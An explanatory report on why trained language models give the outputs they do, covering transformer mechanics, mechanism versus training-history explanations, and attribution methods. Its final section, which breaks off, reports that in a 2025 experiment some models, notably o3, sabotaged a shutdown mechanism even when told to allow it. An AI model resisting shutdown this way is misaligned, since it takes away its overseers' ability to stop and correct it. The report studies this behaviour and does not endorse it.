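# Why a trained AI model produces the outputs it does

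## What it means to ask why a model gave an output

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it, one small piece at a time. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes interpretability, a branch of AI research, as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do. But a "why" question can mean several things, and a good answer to one of them may not answer another.

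When a person types "The capital of Australia is" and a model outputs "Canberra", several explanations of the output can be true at once. An engineer might say that some components of the network carried information about Australia to the end of the sentence, where other components raised the score of "Canberra" above that of every other word. A colleague might point to the model's training text, which contains that sentence, or sentences much like it, many times. Somebody who follows the industry could add that companies build models that answer factual questions because customers want them. Evidence for one of these explanations is often no evidence for the others. The fact that Canberra is the capital shows only that the output was correct, since it would be just as true if the model had hit on the word by luck.

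### How a language model produces a token

The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of many thousands. It replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Most current language models use a design called the transformer, in which each layer adds to the vector at each position in two steps.

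The first step, attention, moves information between positions. At "is", the last word of the prompt, the layer multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a query q. It multiplies the vectors at that position and every earlier one by two other matrices to get a key k and a value v for each position. It computes the product q·k for each position, divides by the square root of the number of entries in q, and converts the results into shares that add up to 1. It then multiplies each value by its share, adds up the results, multiplies the sum by another matrix, and adds the output to the vector at "is". If "Australia" has a share of 0.8, its value gets most of the weight in that sum. A layer runs many of these operations in parallel, and researchers call each one an attention head.

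The other step is a small network called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function (the original transformer replaced negative numbers with zero), and multiplies by a second matrix. Barez and colleagues summarise the division of labour this way: attention mostly routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve facts. If h stands for the vectors that enter a layer, and one leaves out a rescaling step, the vectors that come out are

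h + Attn(h) + MLP(h + Attn(h)).

Each layer only adds to the vector it receives, so the final vector equals the starting vector plus everything the layers added. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because it is a sum, they can ask how much each component contributed to the result, but they can't tell from the sum alone why a component contributed what it did, since that depends on everything the earlier layers had added.

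The entries of all these matrices are the model's weights, also called parameters. Training sets these numbers, which determine how the network computes and stay the same for every prompt. The vectors and other temporary numbers that the network computes while processing an input are its activations, which change with the prompt. One run of the whole calculation is a forward pass.

At the end of the pass, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by one more matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Suppose only two tokens are possible, "Canberra" with a score of 2.0 and "Sydney" with a score of 1.0. Then e² is about 7.39 and e¹ about 2.72, their sum is about 10.11, and the probabilities are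 about 0.73 and 0.27. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 would give the same probabilities, because only the difference between the scores matters. Asking why the model favoured one token over another therefore means asking what produced the difference between their scores.

A separate routine then picks one token at random according to these probabilities. Operators can change the probabilities with a setting called temperature, a number the routine first divides the scores by. At a temperature of 0.5, the scores become 4.0 and 2.0, and the probability of "Canberra" rises to about 0.88. Operators can also set the routine to always take the top token. Without these adjustments, the same model on the same prompt will output "Sydney" about 27 times in 100. The network's computation is the same in those 27 runs as in the other 73. The forward pass explains why "Sydney" had a probability of 0.27, and the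 random draw explains the rest, so a single wrong answer may not have a specific flaw behind it.

The program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again for the next one. A 500-token answer therefore takes 500 rounds of scoring and drawing, and an unlucky early draw becomes part of the input for every later round. This affects what an explanation has to cover. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a basic language model's behaviour as the output of this token-by-token process, but some studies look only at the final output while others include the intermediate steps.

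### What people specify in training

Nobody knows how to choose billions of weights by hand. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how developers instead start with random values and give the model a lot of text and one task, predicting the next word. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more probable, repeating this trillions of times.

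In the two-token example, suppose the scores are reversed early in training, with 0.73 for "Sydney" and 0.27 for "Canberra", and the training text continues with "Canberra". The usual measure of error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, here −ln 0.27, or about 1.31. If the model had given "Canberra" a probability of 0.73, the loss would have been about 0.31. The algorithm calculates which direction of change in each weight would reduce the loss, and nudges the weight a tiny distance that way. Developers usually follow this stage with further training on example conversations and on people's ratings of the model's answers. Barez and colleagues attribute some well-known faults, such as flattery of the user, mainly to this later stage.

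No one writes a rule about Australia. As Barez and colleagues put it, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn." An engineer can usually find the line of code that produced a conventional program's output and see what its author meant it to do, but a trained network has no such line. Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) observed in *Machine behaviour* that the code for training a model can be simple while the resulting model is hard to interpret even for the scientists who made it. In Quanta Magazine, the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg compared this to gardening, where one can plant a seed, water it and weed around it without knowing how the tomato plant works.

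Researchers who have the model can read every weight and record every activation, which is far more than a neuroscientist can get from a brain. But having these numbers isn't enough to explain an output, and a person can't predict the model's answer to a new prompt by looking at them.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the function a system is optimised to perform is the one aspect of it that researchers understand well, because humans write it down as the training objective. But many methods can achieve the same objective. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a cash register. Everyone knows that it adds, but it could do so in decimal or binary, and with gears or silicon. A language model might likewise complete a sentence with "Canberra" because it has stored a link between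 a country and its capital, or because it has memorised a familiar string of words. Either method lowers the loss on that sentence, but the memorised string wouldn't help on a prompt such as "Australia's parliament meets in the city of". Barez and colleagues report that two models with identical outputs can use radically different computations, one robust and one a brittle shortcut, so the objective and the test results together are not enough to determine which algorithm the network learned.

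### Tinbergen's four questions

Biologists faced the ambiguity of "why" long before language models existed. In his 1963 essay "On Aims and Methods of Ethology", Niko Tinbergen separated four problems in ethology, the biological study of behaviour: causation, survival value, evolution and ontogeny (the development of the individual).

We can ask why a bird sings in four ways. The question of mechanism is which activity in the bird's brain, nerves and muscles produces the song. The question of development is how this bird came to sing it, and in many species the bird learned it from adults. The question of current use is what the song does for the bird, such as attracting a mate. The question of evolution is how singing arose and changed among the bird's ancestors. Rahwan and colleagues also use birdsong to warn against treating the answers as rivals. Explaining a song by learning or by evolutionary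 history is not wrong, but a complete understanding takes both.

In 2013 the biologists Patrick Bateson and Kevin Laland pointed out that two of the four problems concern the present: how a behaviour works and what it is currently good for. The other two, how it developed and how it evolved, concern the past. Current use is the easiest to misinterpret, because people take what a trait does now as the reason it exists. As Rahwan and colleagues note, the human hand descends from the fin of a bony fish. Its internal structure still reflects that ancestry, although people would no longer explain the hand by its use in swimming.

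Bergman and Beehner proposed another arrangement in 2021, which Boise State University's *Updating Tinbergen* summarises. They treat mechanism, development and evolution as causes on increasingly long time scales, from the instant to the lifespan to evolutionary time, and current function as a consequence of the behaviour. Both arrangements separate mechanism, which concerns the present, from development, which concerns the past, and this distinction matters most for a trained model.

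### The same questions asked of a model

*Machine behaviour* carried Tinbergen's scheme over to machines, and He and colleagues later reworded it for interpretability. Applied to the Australian example, it comes out roughly like this:

| Question | What it asks about the output "Canberra" | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Which computation gave "Canberra" its high score? | Present |
| Current use | What does an answer like this do for the people who use or sell the model? | Present |
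| Development | Which data, objectives and training steps produced weights that compute this way? | Historical |
| Evolution | Which earlier designs and outside pressures led developers to build this kind of model? | Historical |

Rahwan and colleagues include under development the engineers' choices of architecture and settings, the data they expose the machine to, and the machine's own experience, as when a trading program adjusts to market feedback. Their examples of function concern how institutions select algorithms. A social media site that maximises engagement may feed political polarisation, but a site that does not maximise engagement may go out of business, so engagement-maximising algorithms become common. Evolution covers how old choices persist. Engineers reuse parts of earlier algorithms in new settings, so a design that succeeded early on keeps shaping systems with quite different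 jobs.

Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy with animals is loose. Most animals inherit from two parents in a single event, whereas a software update can pass one change to millions of driverless cars at once, and algorithms have designers with aims. For language models, it is also unclear whether training is more like development or evolution. *Machine behaviour* treats it as development, like a bird's learning. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* instead compares the pressure of the training objective to the evolutionary pressures that shape an organism. Work on simple ciphers, described by He and colleagues, takes a similar approach. It explains a model's decoding by its tendency toward tokens that were probable in the training data, rather than starting with a search for a "cipher-decoding" circuit. Both comparisons are partly right. Training happens to an individual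 model, as learning does, but it also builds nearly all of the model's abilities from random numbers, which is more than a bird's upbringing does. The choice hardly matters for explaining an output, since training came before the output either way.

A conversation with a trained model is harder to classify. A model will often perform a task better when people put examples of it into the prompt. He and colleagues mention this effect, called in-context learning, as a possible kind of development over the machine's "lifetime". But the examples change only the input and not the weights, so explaining how the model turns that longer input into an output is a question about mechanism. To explain how the model came to have weights that can use examples this way, we have to look at its training.

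Prediction error shaped the model's weights during training, but in ordinary use no program compares the output with a correct answer, computes a loss or adjusts the weights. People who say that a model gave an answer "because it is trying to predict the next word" are confusing how the model was trained with what happens when it is used. The existence of a training objective also doesn't show whether the finished network contains anything like a goal of its own.

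### Present-mechanism and historical explanation

Interpretability research mostly seeks two kinds of answer. A present-mechanism explanation describes how the finished model's weights turn a given input into its output. It is a case of what philosophers of science call mechanistic explanation, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) defines as identifying the parts of a mechanism, the causal interactions between them, and the organisation through which they produce the phenomenon. A historical explanation describes which data, objectives and training steps made the model behave as it does.

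We can know the present-mechanism explanation of an output without knowing the historical one, and vice versa. Suppose someone typed in billions of weights by hand, without any training, and by coincidence they matched those of a trained model. On any given prompt, both models would compute the same activations and scores, so the same present-mechanism explanation would hold for both, but the historical explanation would be true only of the trained one. Conversely, suppose a company kept a complete record of a training run, including every document in order and every random choice. An engineer could in principle use it to reproduce the weights and still not know what algorithm they carry out.

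The two kinds of explanation also support different predictions. A correct present-mechanism explanation lets researchers predict what would happen to the output if somebody changed the prompt or altered an activation during the calculation. A historical explanation lets them predict what the model would have been like if the developers had left out some of the data or rewarded different answers. Testing the first kind of prediction requires access to the model. Testing the second directly requires training another model, which is very expensive for a large one, so researchers often have to estimate.

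The rest of this report focuses mainly on mechanism. He and colleagues call it the standard focus of mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internal computations, and most of the available methods address it. The report also covers development, because even a good description of a mechanism does not explain how it came to exist. Developers would also have to change the development process to keep a fault out of the next model, since work on the finished network can only repair the fault in that network. Current use and evolution come up less often because they affect an output mainly through developers' decisions about data, objectives and design, so a historical explanation that goes back far enough will include them anyway.

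An older case from image recognition, which He and colleagues recount, shows how both questions apply to one behaviour. In 2018 Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that paired the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, and found that the networks they tested relied more on texture than on shape to name the object. This partly explains the present mechanism, because it identifies what in the picture drives the answer, though not the computation in between. The finding didn't show whether the networks' design or their training was responsible. In 2020 Hermann and colleagues examined how the bias may come from the training data rather than the architecture. Researchers disagree about which kind of question makes for better science, but here the finding about texture was needed to predict the next mistake, while anyone who wanted a network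 without the bias had to know where it came from.

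## Arguments for explaining the finished model, and for explaining its training

The case for concentrating on the finished model starts from how the program runs. A forward pass uses the input and the weights and nothing else. The training data play no part in the calculation, and neither do earlier versions of the weights. In symbols,

P(output | input, weights, history) = P(output | input, weights).

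The left side is the probability of an output for someone who knows the input, the weights and the whole training history. The right side leaves out the history, and the probability stays the same. Philosophers of science would say that the weights screen off the history from the output. In the two-token example, the model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.73. Learning whether the training text contained the sentence once or ten thousand times would not change that number. The input means everything that reaches the network, including any instructions an operator puts ahead of the user's message. The temperature is the same on both sides.

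The equation shows only that the training history adds nothing to a prediction made from the weights. The history is still informative to someone who doesn't have the weights, because a model is more likely to output "Canberra" if its training text contained the fact. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) mentions an account on which X explains Y whenever knowing X changes the probability of Y, and by that standard the history explains the output for this person. The equation also stays true if we replace "history" with a correct description of the circuit behind the output, since anyone could in principle work that description out from the weights, so if adding nothing to the prediction made an account worthless, interpretability research would be worthless too.

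The argument is stronger in terms of causes, because training affects the output only through the weights. Changing the weights alone could change the output probabilities, but changing the history would not if the weights stayed the same. So anyone who wants to know what would alter a model's answer to a particular prompt has to study the weights.

### Identical weights from different data

The hand-typed model in the previous section was imaginary, but *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) argued that real training runs on different data can also produce the same weights. The training algorithm usually takes a small batch of examples, calculates a change to each weight for each example, and applies the average. Two examples that give changes of 0.3 and 0.1 to a weight therefore have the same effect on it as two others that give 0.25 and 0.15.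 Real batches would have to match on every weight at once, which is much harder, but the paper concluded that two datasets with no examples in common could feasibly produce the same weights, allowing for a small error at each step.

Such a pair would support the equation, but it would limit what anyone can learn from the weights. The paper was about machine unlearning, in which a company removes the influence of a person's data from a model. If different data can lead to the same weights, the company can't prove the removal by showing the weights, so the paper called for auditable evidence of the procedure instead.

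### Why a complete record of the calculation is not enough

If the weights and the input determine the probabilities, anyone who has both can trace how the network computes them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the complete trace of a network's computation on one input a "straightforward explanation". If the network computes a function f and gives y for the input x, the trace lists every step from x to y, and amounts to a formal proof that f(x) = y. Every network has such a trace for every input, but they consider it a poor explanation in most cases because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

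A full trace of a model's arithmetic is too long to be useful to a reader. A model with 7 billion weights performs roughly 14 billion multiplications and additions to predict one token. At fifty operations to a page, the trace would fill 280 million pages. Changing one word in the prompt would produce another 280 million pages, and the reader couldn't tell from the old ones which parts still applied.

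In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can understand a machine that processes information. The computational level concerns what the machine computes and why that is the appropriate thing to compute. The algorithmic level concerns how the machine represents its input and output, and the procedure that turns one into the other. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out the procedure. In a cash register, the computation is addition, the algorithm might be carrying digits in decimal, and the implementation is gears or silicon.

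In a neural network, the implementation level consists of the matrix multiplications and the chips that perform them. The complete trace belongs to this level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers know essentially everything there is to know formally about it. Researchers lack an account at the higher levels, in terms of the features the network learned and the procedure it applies to them.

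Ayonrinde and Jaburi also propose four criteria for an explanation in mechanistic interpretability. It must be model-level, covering the network but not the sampling routine or other software around it. It must be ontic, referring to things that really exist in the model. "The pen fell off the desk because the aether pushed it" gives a cause but fails this test because there is no aether. The explanation must also be causal-mechanistic, following the causes step by step without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms" refers to real things but skips the steps. Finally, the explanation must be falsifiable, making predictions that could turn out wrong.

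The requirement of no gaps is hard to meet. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, discuss a similar proposal to accept only complete causal pathways from input to output, and note that it would exclude most early work in the field. For example, a well-known finding is that attention heads called induction heads help a model continue "ABABA" with "B" by finding an earlier "A" and the token that followed it, but this doesn't explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that complete explanations of complicated systems would be burdensome and counterproductive, so researchers have to simplify. The restriction to the network is also a limitation, because many AI products search the web, call other programs or combine several models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that an account of the network alone may not explain what such a product does.

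The complete trace seems to meet all four criteria. It concerns the network, refers to real activations, leaves no gaps, and would be wrong if a single number in it were wrong. The criteria therefore identify a kind of explanation, but we can't use them to judge which explanations of that kind are good. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) addresses this problem, partly in response to a case in which two teams had offered apparently valid but incompatible explanations of the same model.

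One of the qualities they recommend is fruitfulness, the probability that an explanation E gives to data nobody had when they devised it. Another comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who argued that good explanations are hard to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi express this with the score

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E),

where Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the data already collected and k(E) measures its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises its score. The trace of "Canberra" predicts its one output perfectly, so Acc(E) is 1 and its logarithm is 0, the highest value possible. But if k counts length, we could raise the score by deleting a step that made no difference to the answer. An account that said which few components mattered, and also predicted the capital of another country, would do better on both counts.

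### One training recipe, several mechanisms

Comparing training runs provides another test of the argument. Developers can keep the data, objective and network design the same and change only the seed, a number that controls a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. A counting rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A nesting rule also requires that, reading from left to right, the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones. The string "())(" passes the counting rule but fails the nesting rule, because its first three symbols include one opening parenthesis and two closing ones.

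Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so a model could get every string right by using either rule. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on such strings. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 strings that satisfied only one of the rules. Some models followed the counting rule, others followed the nesting rule, and a small group seemed to use only the first symbol.

Much of this variation came from design and training settings. The 270 models covered 18 combinations of depth, width and weight decay (a setting that pulls weights toward zero), with 15 runs of each. For example, no one-layer model learned the nesting rule. The seed also affected which rule models with two or three layers learned.

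An older experiment better isolates the effect of randomness in training. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) describes image models that all began from the same pretrained weights, so only the batching of the training examples differed between runs. In the two setups that generalised best, one or two of the five runs did much worse than the others on all three sets of unfamiliar images. Models that give different answers to the same image must differ somewhere in their computation, so the training setup had not determined the mechanism.

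Other comparisons found more agreement. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) followed Pythia-14M, a small language model, as it learned to tell apart the meanings of ambiguous words. The ability developed in much the same way across seeds, but the attention heads most responsible for it were in different layers. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four seeds using maps of how attention heads respond to different tokens, and reported an "astonishing degree of universality" in the large-scale structure. But the researchers examined only one of the four seeds closely and could not explain the differences they saw.

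How much two mechanisms differ also depends on the level of description. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) studied networks that add numbers as on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. Some networks used the "Clock" algorithm, which treats the numbers as angles and adds them. Others, with a different width or strength of attention, tended to use a qualitatively different method, the "Pizza" algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argued that, despite low-level differences, both algorithms carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a method for recovering a number from its remainders.

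*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends judging a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand, rather than asking which description is the true one. Biologists can similarly study an organ, its cells or the molecules inside them, and each level has its own mechanisms. For the parentheses models, a description that treats counting and nesting as the same thing would not help anyone predict their answer to "())(".

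These results favour studying the finished model when the question is about one model. Someone who knew the training recipe for a two-layer parentheses model but not its random seed often couldn't tell which rule it had learned. But the results also cast doubt on conclusions about language models in general that are drawn from studying one model, since the findings may be specific to its seed.

### Practical grounds

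Researchers also have practical reasons to start with the finished model. Many companies do not disclose their training data. In *Quanta Magazine*'s "To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves" (2025), the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra said that even companies that give outsiders some access to a model's internals rarely share checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training. Access to more than one training run of a large model is even rarer.

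An auditor often has to judge a particular model. For example, a hospital may want to know whether a model will give dangerous advice about drug doses. A clean training record would be reassuring, but another run with the same record might have produced a model that behaves differently. Patients will be affected by the model the hospital installs, so a fault in its weights matters however it got there.

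These are good reasons for outsiders, but they depend on what companies choose to release. Secrecy doesn't prevent a developer from studying its own data and checkpoints. For outsiders, it also obstructs work on finished models because, as Saphra noted in the same interview, the internals of proprietary models are hard to access.

### The case for studying training

Saphra had set out the opposing view in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023). The title is her name for methods that look only at a model's final state and ignore how it developed. She recounts that Europeans believed for centuries that a bird with a cuckoo's egg in its nest was honoured to have a guest. Without considering how the cuckoo's role evolved, it would have been hard to see that the bird was being tricked. She thinks researchers who find a neat structure in a trained network are likewise prone to invent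 a pleasing story about its purpose.

A structure in the model may also be vestigial, like the human tailbone, meaning that the model used it early in training and no longer does. It may be a side effect that never did anything useful. Or it may have been a necessary step toward something else, as sensitivity to light had to come before the complex eye.

Researchers can test a structure's importance by disabling it and seeing whether the model gets worse. Saphra objects that this puts the network in a state that never occurred in training, and the network may fail for that reason alone. In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, she describes how a model might outgrow a structure after other parts have become entangled with it, so that removing it does damage even though the model no longer relies on it. A test on the finished model might also make a structure look unimportant even though the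 model could not have reached its final state without it.

The parable concerns the tawny-flanked prinia, an African bird whose eggs carry markings unique to each female. European scientists assumed the markings were camouflage, but Charles Swynnerton proposed that they help the bird tell its own eggs from those of the cuckoo finch, which lays in prinia nests. Later evidence supported him. The eggs of the cuckoo finch's favourite hosts have more individual markings than those of other nesting birds, and host species that spread to islands without such parasites gradually lose the elaborate patterns on their eggs.

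Saphra uses the story to sort evidence by whether it is observational, correlational across many individuals, or causal, and by whether it concerns the finished product or its development. Any of the three types can concern either one. The comparison between host species concerns the finished product and needs no historical record, while the loss of markings on islands concerns development because it is a change over generations. She asks for the same variety of evidence in AI research, and recommends applying any analysis of a finished model to several training checkpoints as well.

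Her position is more moderate than the word "creationism" suggests. In The Gradient, she wrote that "not all claims require any observation of the training process". Researchers can study a finished model to establish that certain neurons activate when the input has a certain property, or that some information remains accessible inside the network. She compares such claims to ancient people's knowledge that eyes see and hearts pump blood, and jokingly adds that "brains are refrigerators", a reference to the mistaken ancient belief that the brain cooled the blood. She also says that causal claims require interventions, and that some findings from watching training may need experiments to confirm them.

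Most of this argument holds up as an argument about evidence. If a structure is vestigial, that is a fact about the present model, and the equation is compatible with it. But today's tests can miss such facts, and checkpoints can reveal them. Li and colleagues, including Saphra, suspect that the models' tendency to look at the first symbol was left over from early training and that the models suppressed it on familiar strings. Tests on those strings alone would not have exposed it.

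The same experiment also shows that a model's behaviour can sometimes be predicted without knowing its training history. The team found attention heads that tracked violations of the nesting rule on familiar strings, and models with such heads usually followed that rule on unfamiliar strings. When the researchers disabled these heads, they found that some had worked against the nesting rule, so a pattern could predict a model's behaviour without causing it. The prediction required comparing many finished models, but no training checkpoints.

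Saphra went further in Quanta Magazine, saying that without understanding a model's origins "you don't understand why anything works". She distinguished *how* a model works from *why* it works that way. A researcher might find that increasing one neuron's activation produces more French, she said, and still not know why the model came to work like that. Her distinction matches the one between present-mechanism and historical explanations, but her stronger claim is harder to accept. Two models with identical weights but different origins work the same way, so someone could understand how either produces French without knowing its origin.

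### Is a single output worth explaining?

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that a science of AI should ask why a model developed a behaviour, because an account of the training process can apply to every model the process produces. They accept that asking "why did a model do X on Y input" is useful to companies that need product assurance or have to comply with rules, but they call the question "fundamentally limited" on a scientific level.

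The title of Biderman and colleagues' paper refers to film-makers who leave mistakes made on set for the editors to correct. When the image generator DALL-E 2 mostly produced white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. Biderman and colleagues object that this made the pictures more varied but left the bias in the model.

They propose to measure progress by three abilities, each harder than the one before. Researchers should be able to predict a property of a model from its training setup, then to notice when a training run is going wrong and redirect it, and eventually to design training that reliably produces the properties they want. Developers can already predict the loss fairly well from the model's size and the computing budget. These abilities would be signs of understanding but not the same as understanding, since someone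 could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs without knowing why it arises.

Biderman and colleagues answer four rival views in their paper. Some engineers think that large experiments, benchmarks and later fixes are enough as long as systems keep improving. Biderman and colleagues reply that without a theory nobody can anticipate failures or know whether a fix will work elsewhere. To sceptics who say that networks are too complicated, or training too random, for any theory, they reply that thermodynamics and genetics also deal with random processes, and that even partial theories can guide expectations. Others would let AI systems do the research, whether or not people can follow the results. Biderman and colleagues say this confuses better models with better understanding. Safety researchers may feel they must reduce harm now and can't wait for a theory. Biderman and colleagues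 consider that concern legitimate and want their science to supplement such work.

The rivals the paper considers don't include the argument that the weights screen off the training history, so the paper does little to weaken the auditor's case. Its objection to explaining a single output has force if science aims to find general laws. But scientists also explain particular things, such as one earthquake or the source of one outbreak, and they don't regard that work as inferior. An explanation of one output can also test a general claim about how models store facts.

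The paper also ties generality closely to training, although Saphra's own scheme separates them. Li and colleagues reached a general conclusion by comparing finished models, and a detailed study of one training run could explain only that run. Biderman and colleagues argue more convincingly that developers who want to prevent a behaviour need to know how training produces it.

### Two meanings of "function"

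Part of the disagreement comes from an ambiguity in what a component is for. In his 1975 paper "Functional Analysis", the philosopher Robert Cummins argued that a part's function is what it contributes to some ability of the larger system. A heart's function is to pump, because pumping helps explain how the body circulates blood. This causal-role account describes what a part does now.

Larry Wright had offered a different account in "Functions" (1973). On his view, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X's being there. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but animals have hearts because of the pumping. Later philosophers developed this idea into the selected-effect account, on which a part's function is whatever effect led selection to preserve it.

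The causal-role and selected-effect accounts of function disagree about the hand-typed model, which has the same weights as the trained one. Each of its components has the same causal role as its counterpart in the trained model, but none has a selected effect, because no process put it there for what it does. Once a model's weights are known, its history therefore adds information about its components' selected effects, but not about their causal roles or the model's outputs.

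These questions are easy to confuse, as the prinia's eggs show. Swynnerton and his opponents disagreed about why the eggs have the markings, which is a question about selected effects, so evolution was the right kind of evidence. The island birds provide no evidence on the separate question of how a prinia's body puts pigment on a shell. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of mechanistic interpretability excludes explanations by purpose, such as saying that the heart exists to pump blood. A researcher who follows their definition can describe a component's causal role but has to look elsewhere to learn why training kept it.

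A version of Wright's account applies to training, even though training does not select among rival organisms. If the algorithm strengthened an attention head because doing so reduced the loss, the head is there partly because of what it does. A structure that arose as a side effect of some other change would not be there for that reason, even if it looked just as orderly in the finished network.

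Suppose researchers find a component that makes a model agree with whatever the user believes. They can describe its causal role and disable it without knowing where it came from. If training strengthened the component because human raters rewarded agreement, then it is doing what training selected it to do, and developers who reuse those ratings will probably get something like it again. If it came from polite conversations in the original training text, new ratings might not remove the cause. Barez and colleagues report that researchers increasingly combine the two kinds of work. They use a model's internals to form a hypothesis about where a behaviour came from, then check it against the training data.

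## Changing the input and watching the output

Anyone who can send prompts to a model can start looking for the cause of an output, even without access to the weights or training data. They can change one element of the prompt, keep everything else the same, and see whether the output changes. Researchers call this a counterfactual test because it compares what the model did with what it would have done on a slightly different input.

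Suppose a model praises an essay, and somebody suspects that it does so because the user wrote "I wrote this". The tester prepares a second prompt that reads "A stranger wrote this" and is otherwise identical. Since the sampling routine draws tokens at random, one answer to each prompt would prove little. The tester therefore runs both prompts many times and compares how often the outcome Y, here praise, occurs:

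effect = P(Y | original prompt) − P(Y | changed prompt).

If the model praises the essay in 70% of 1,000 runs with the first prompt and 45% of 1,000 runs with the second, the effect is 25 percentage points. The standard error of that difference, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance, is about 2 points. With only 20 runs of each prompt, the standard error would be about 15 points, and a 25-point difference could easily be due to chance.

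Keeping everything else the same is hard. The tester has to fix the model version, the temperature and any hidden instructions from the operator. Even then, changing "I" to "a stranger" changes more than the stated author, because it also suggests that the user won't be hurt by criticism, and the model may be responding to that. Testers can try several wordings of each version to see whether the effect survives, but they have to think of the alternatives themselves.

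A test that removes one element at a time also fails when two elements are each enough to produce the output. If a prompt mentions both Australia and the Australian parliament, deleting either phrase alone may leave "Canberra" as probable as before. Someone who relied on these two tests would wrongly conclude that neither phrase mattered.

### Dividing the credit among parts of the input

Input attribution methods estimate how much each part of the input contributed to an output. Many use gradients, which measure how fast the output would change if one number in the input changed slightly. Computing a gradient normally requires access to the weights, so someone who can only send prompts can't use gradient-based methods.

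The simplest method takes the gradient at the actual input, but this has the same trouble with redundant clues. Let a and b be the strengths of two clues in the prompt, each 0 when absent and 1 when present. Suppose the difference in score between "Canberra" and "Sydney" is

F(a, b) = min(3, 3a + 3b).

Either clue alone raises the difference to its maximum of 3. When both are present, a small change to either has no effect, so both gradients are zero.

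Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017, addresses this by starting from a baseline input x′, such as a blank one, and moving in a straight line to the actual input x. For input number i, the attribution is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The integral is the average gradient along the path, which a computer estimates by averaging the gradient at a series of points. In the example, both clues grow together from 0 to 1. The gradient for each clue is 3 during the first half of the path and 0 after that, because F has reached its maximum. The average is 1.5, so each clue gets 1.5 of the credit. The shares add up to 3, the difference between F at the actual input and F at the baseline. For any smooth enough function, the shares always add up to this difference.

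The answer depends on the baseline. If the baseline had lacked only the first clue, F would have been 3 along the whole path and both shares would have been zero, as in the deletion test. Both results are valid, but the first comes from comparing the prompt with a blank and the second from comparing it with a prompt that still mentions Australia, so the user has to decide which comparison they want. With text, each token enters the network as a vector, and the points along the path usually correspond to no real word, so the method relies partly on the network's response to inputs unlike any it was trained on.

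The shares also don't show how the clues combine. A different function, F(a, b) = 1.5a + 1.5b, gives the same attributions from the blank baseline, but here each clue contributes half and neither is enough alone. Deleting one clue would distinguish the two functions, because the score difference would fall to 1.5 in the second and stay at 3 in the first.

For image classifiers, researchers often display attributions as a saliency map, a picture in which the important pixels are bright. A map that highlights the bird in a photograph can look convincing even if it doesn't depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working backwards, and comparing the maps before and after. Maps from plain gradients changed,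 as they should. But maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, barely changed when the layers near the output were random, even though the network could no longer classify anything. These methods acted somewhat like edge detectors, which pick out the outlines of objects in any picture.

Integrated gradients multiplies by the input, and Adebayo and colleagues warned that this can make the picture's outline appear in the map whatever the weights are. A map that fails the randomisation test can't explain a trained network's decision, but passing the test doesn't guarantee that a map is accurate. A similar dispute later arose over transformers. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers began presenting attention patterns as explanations, and others objected that attention may not be enough to explain what a model does.

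### Why did models resist being shut down?

A dispute from 2025 shows how much the choice of prompts matters. Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would cause their machine to shut down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism. OpenAI's o3 did so often, and sometimes even when told to allow the shutdown. One explanation was that the models had something like a drive to survive.

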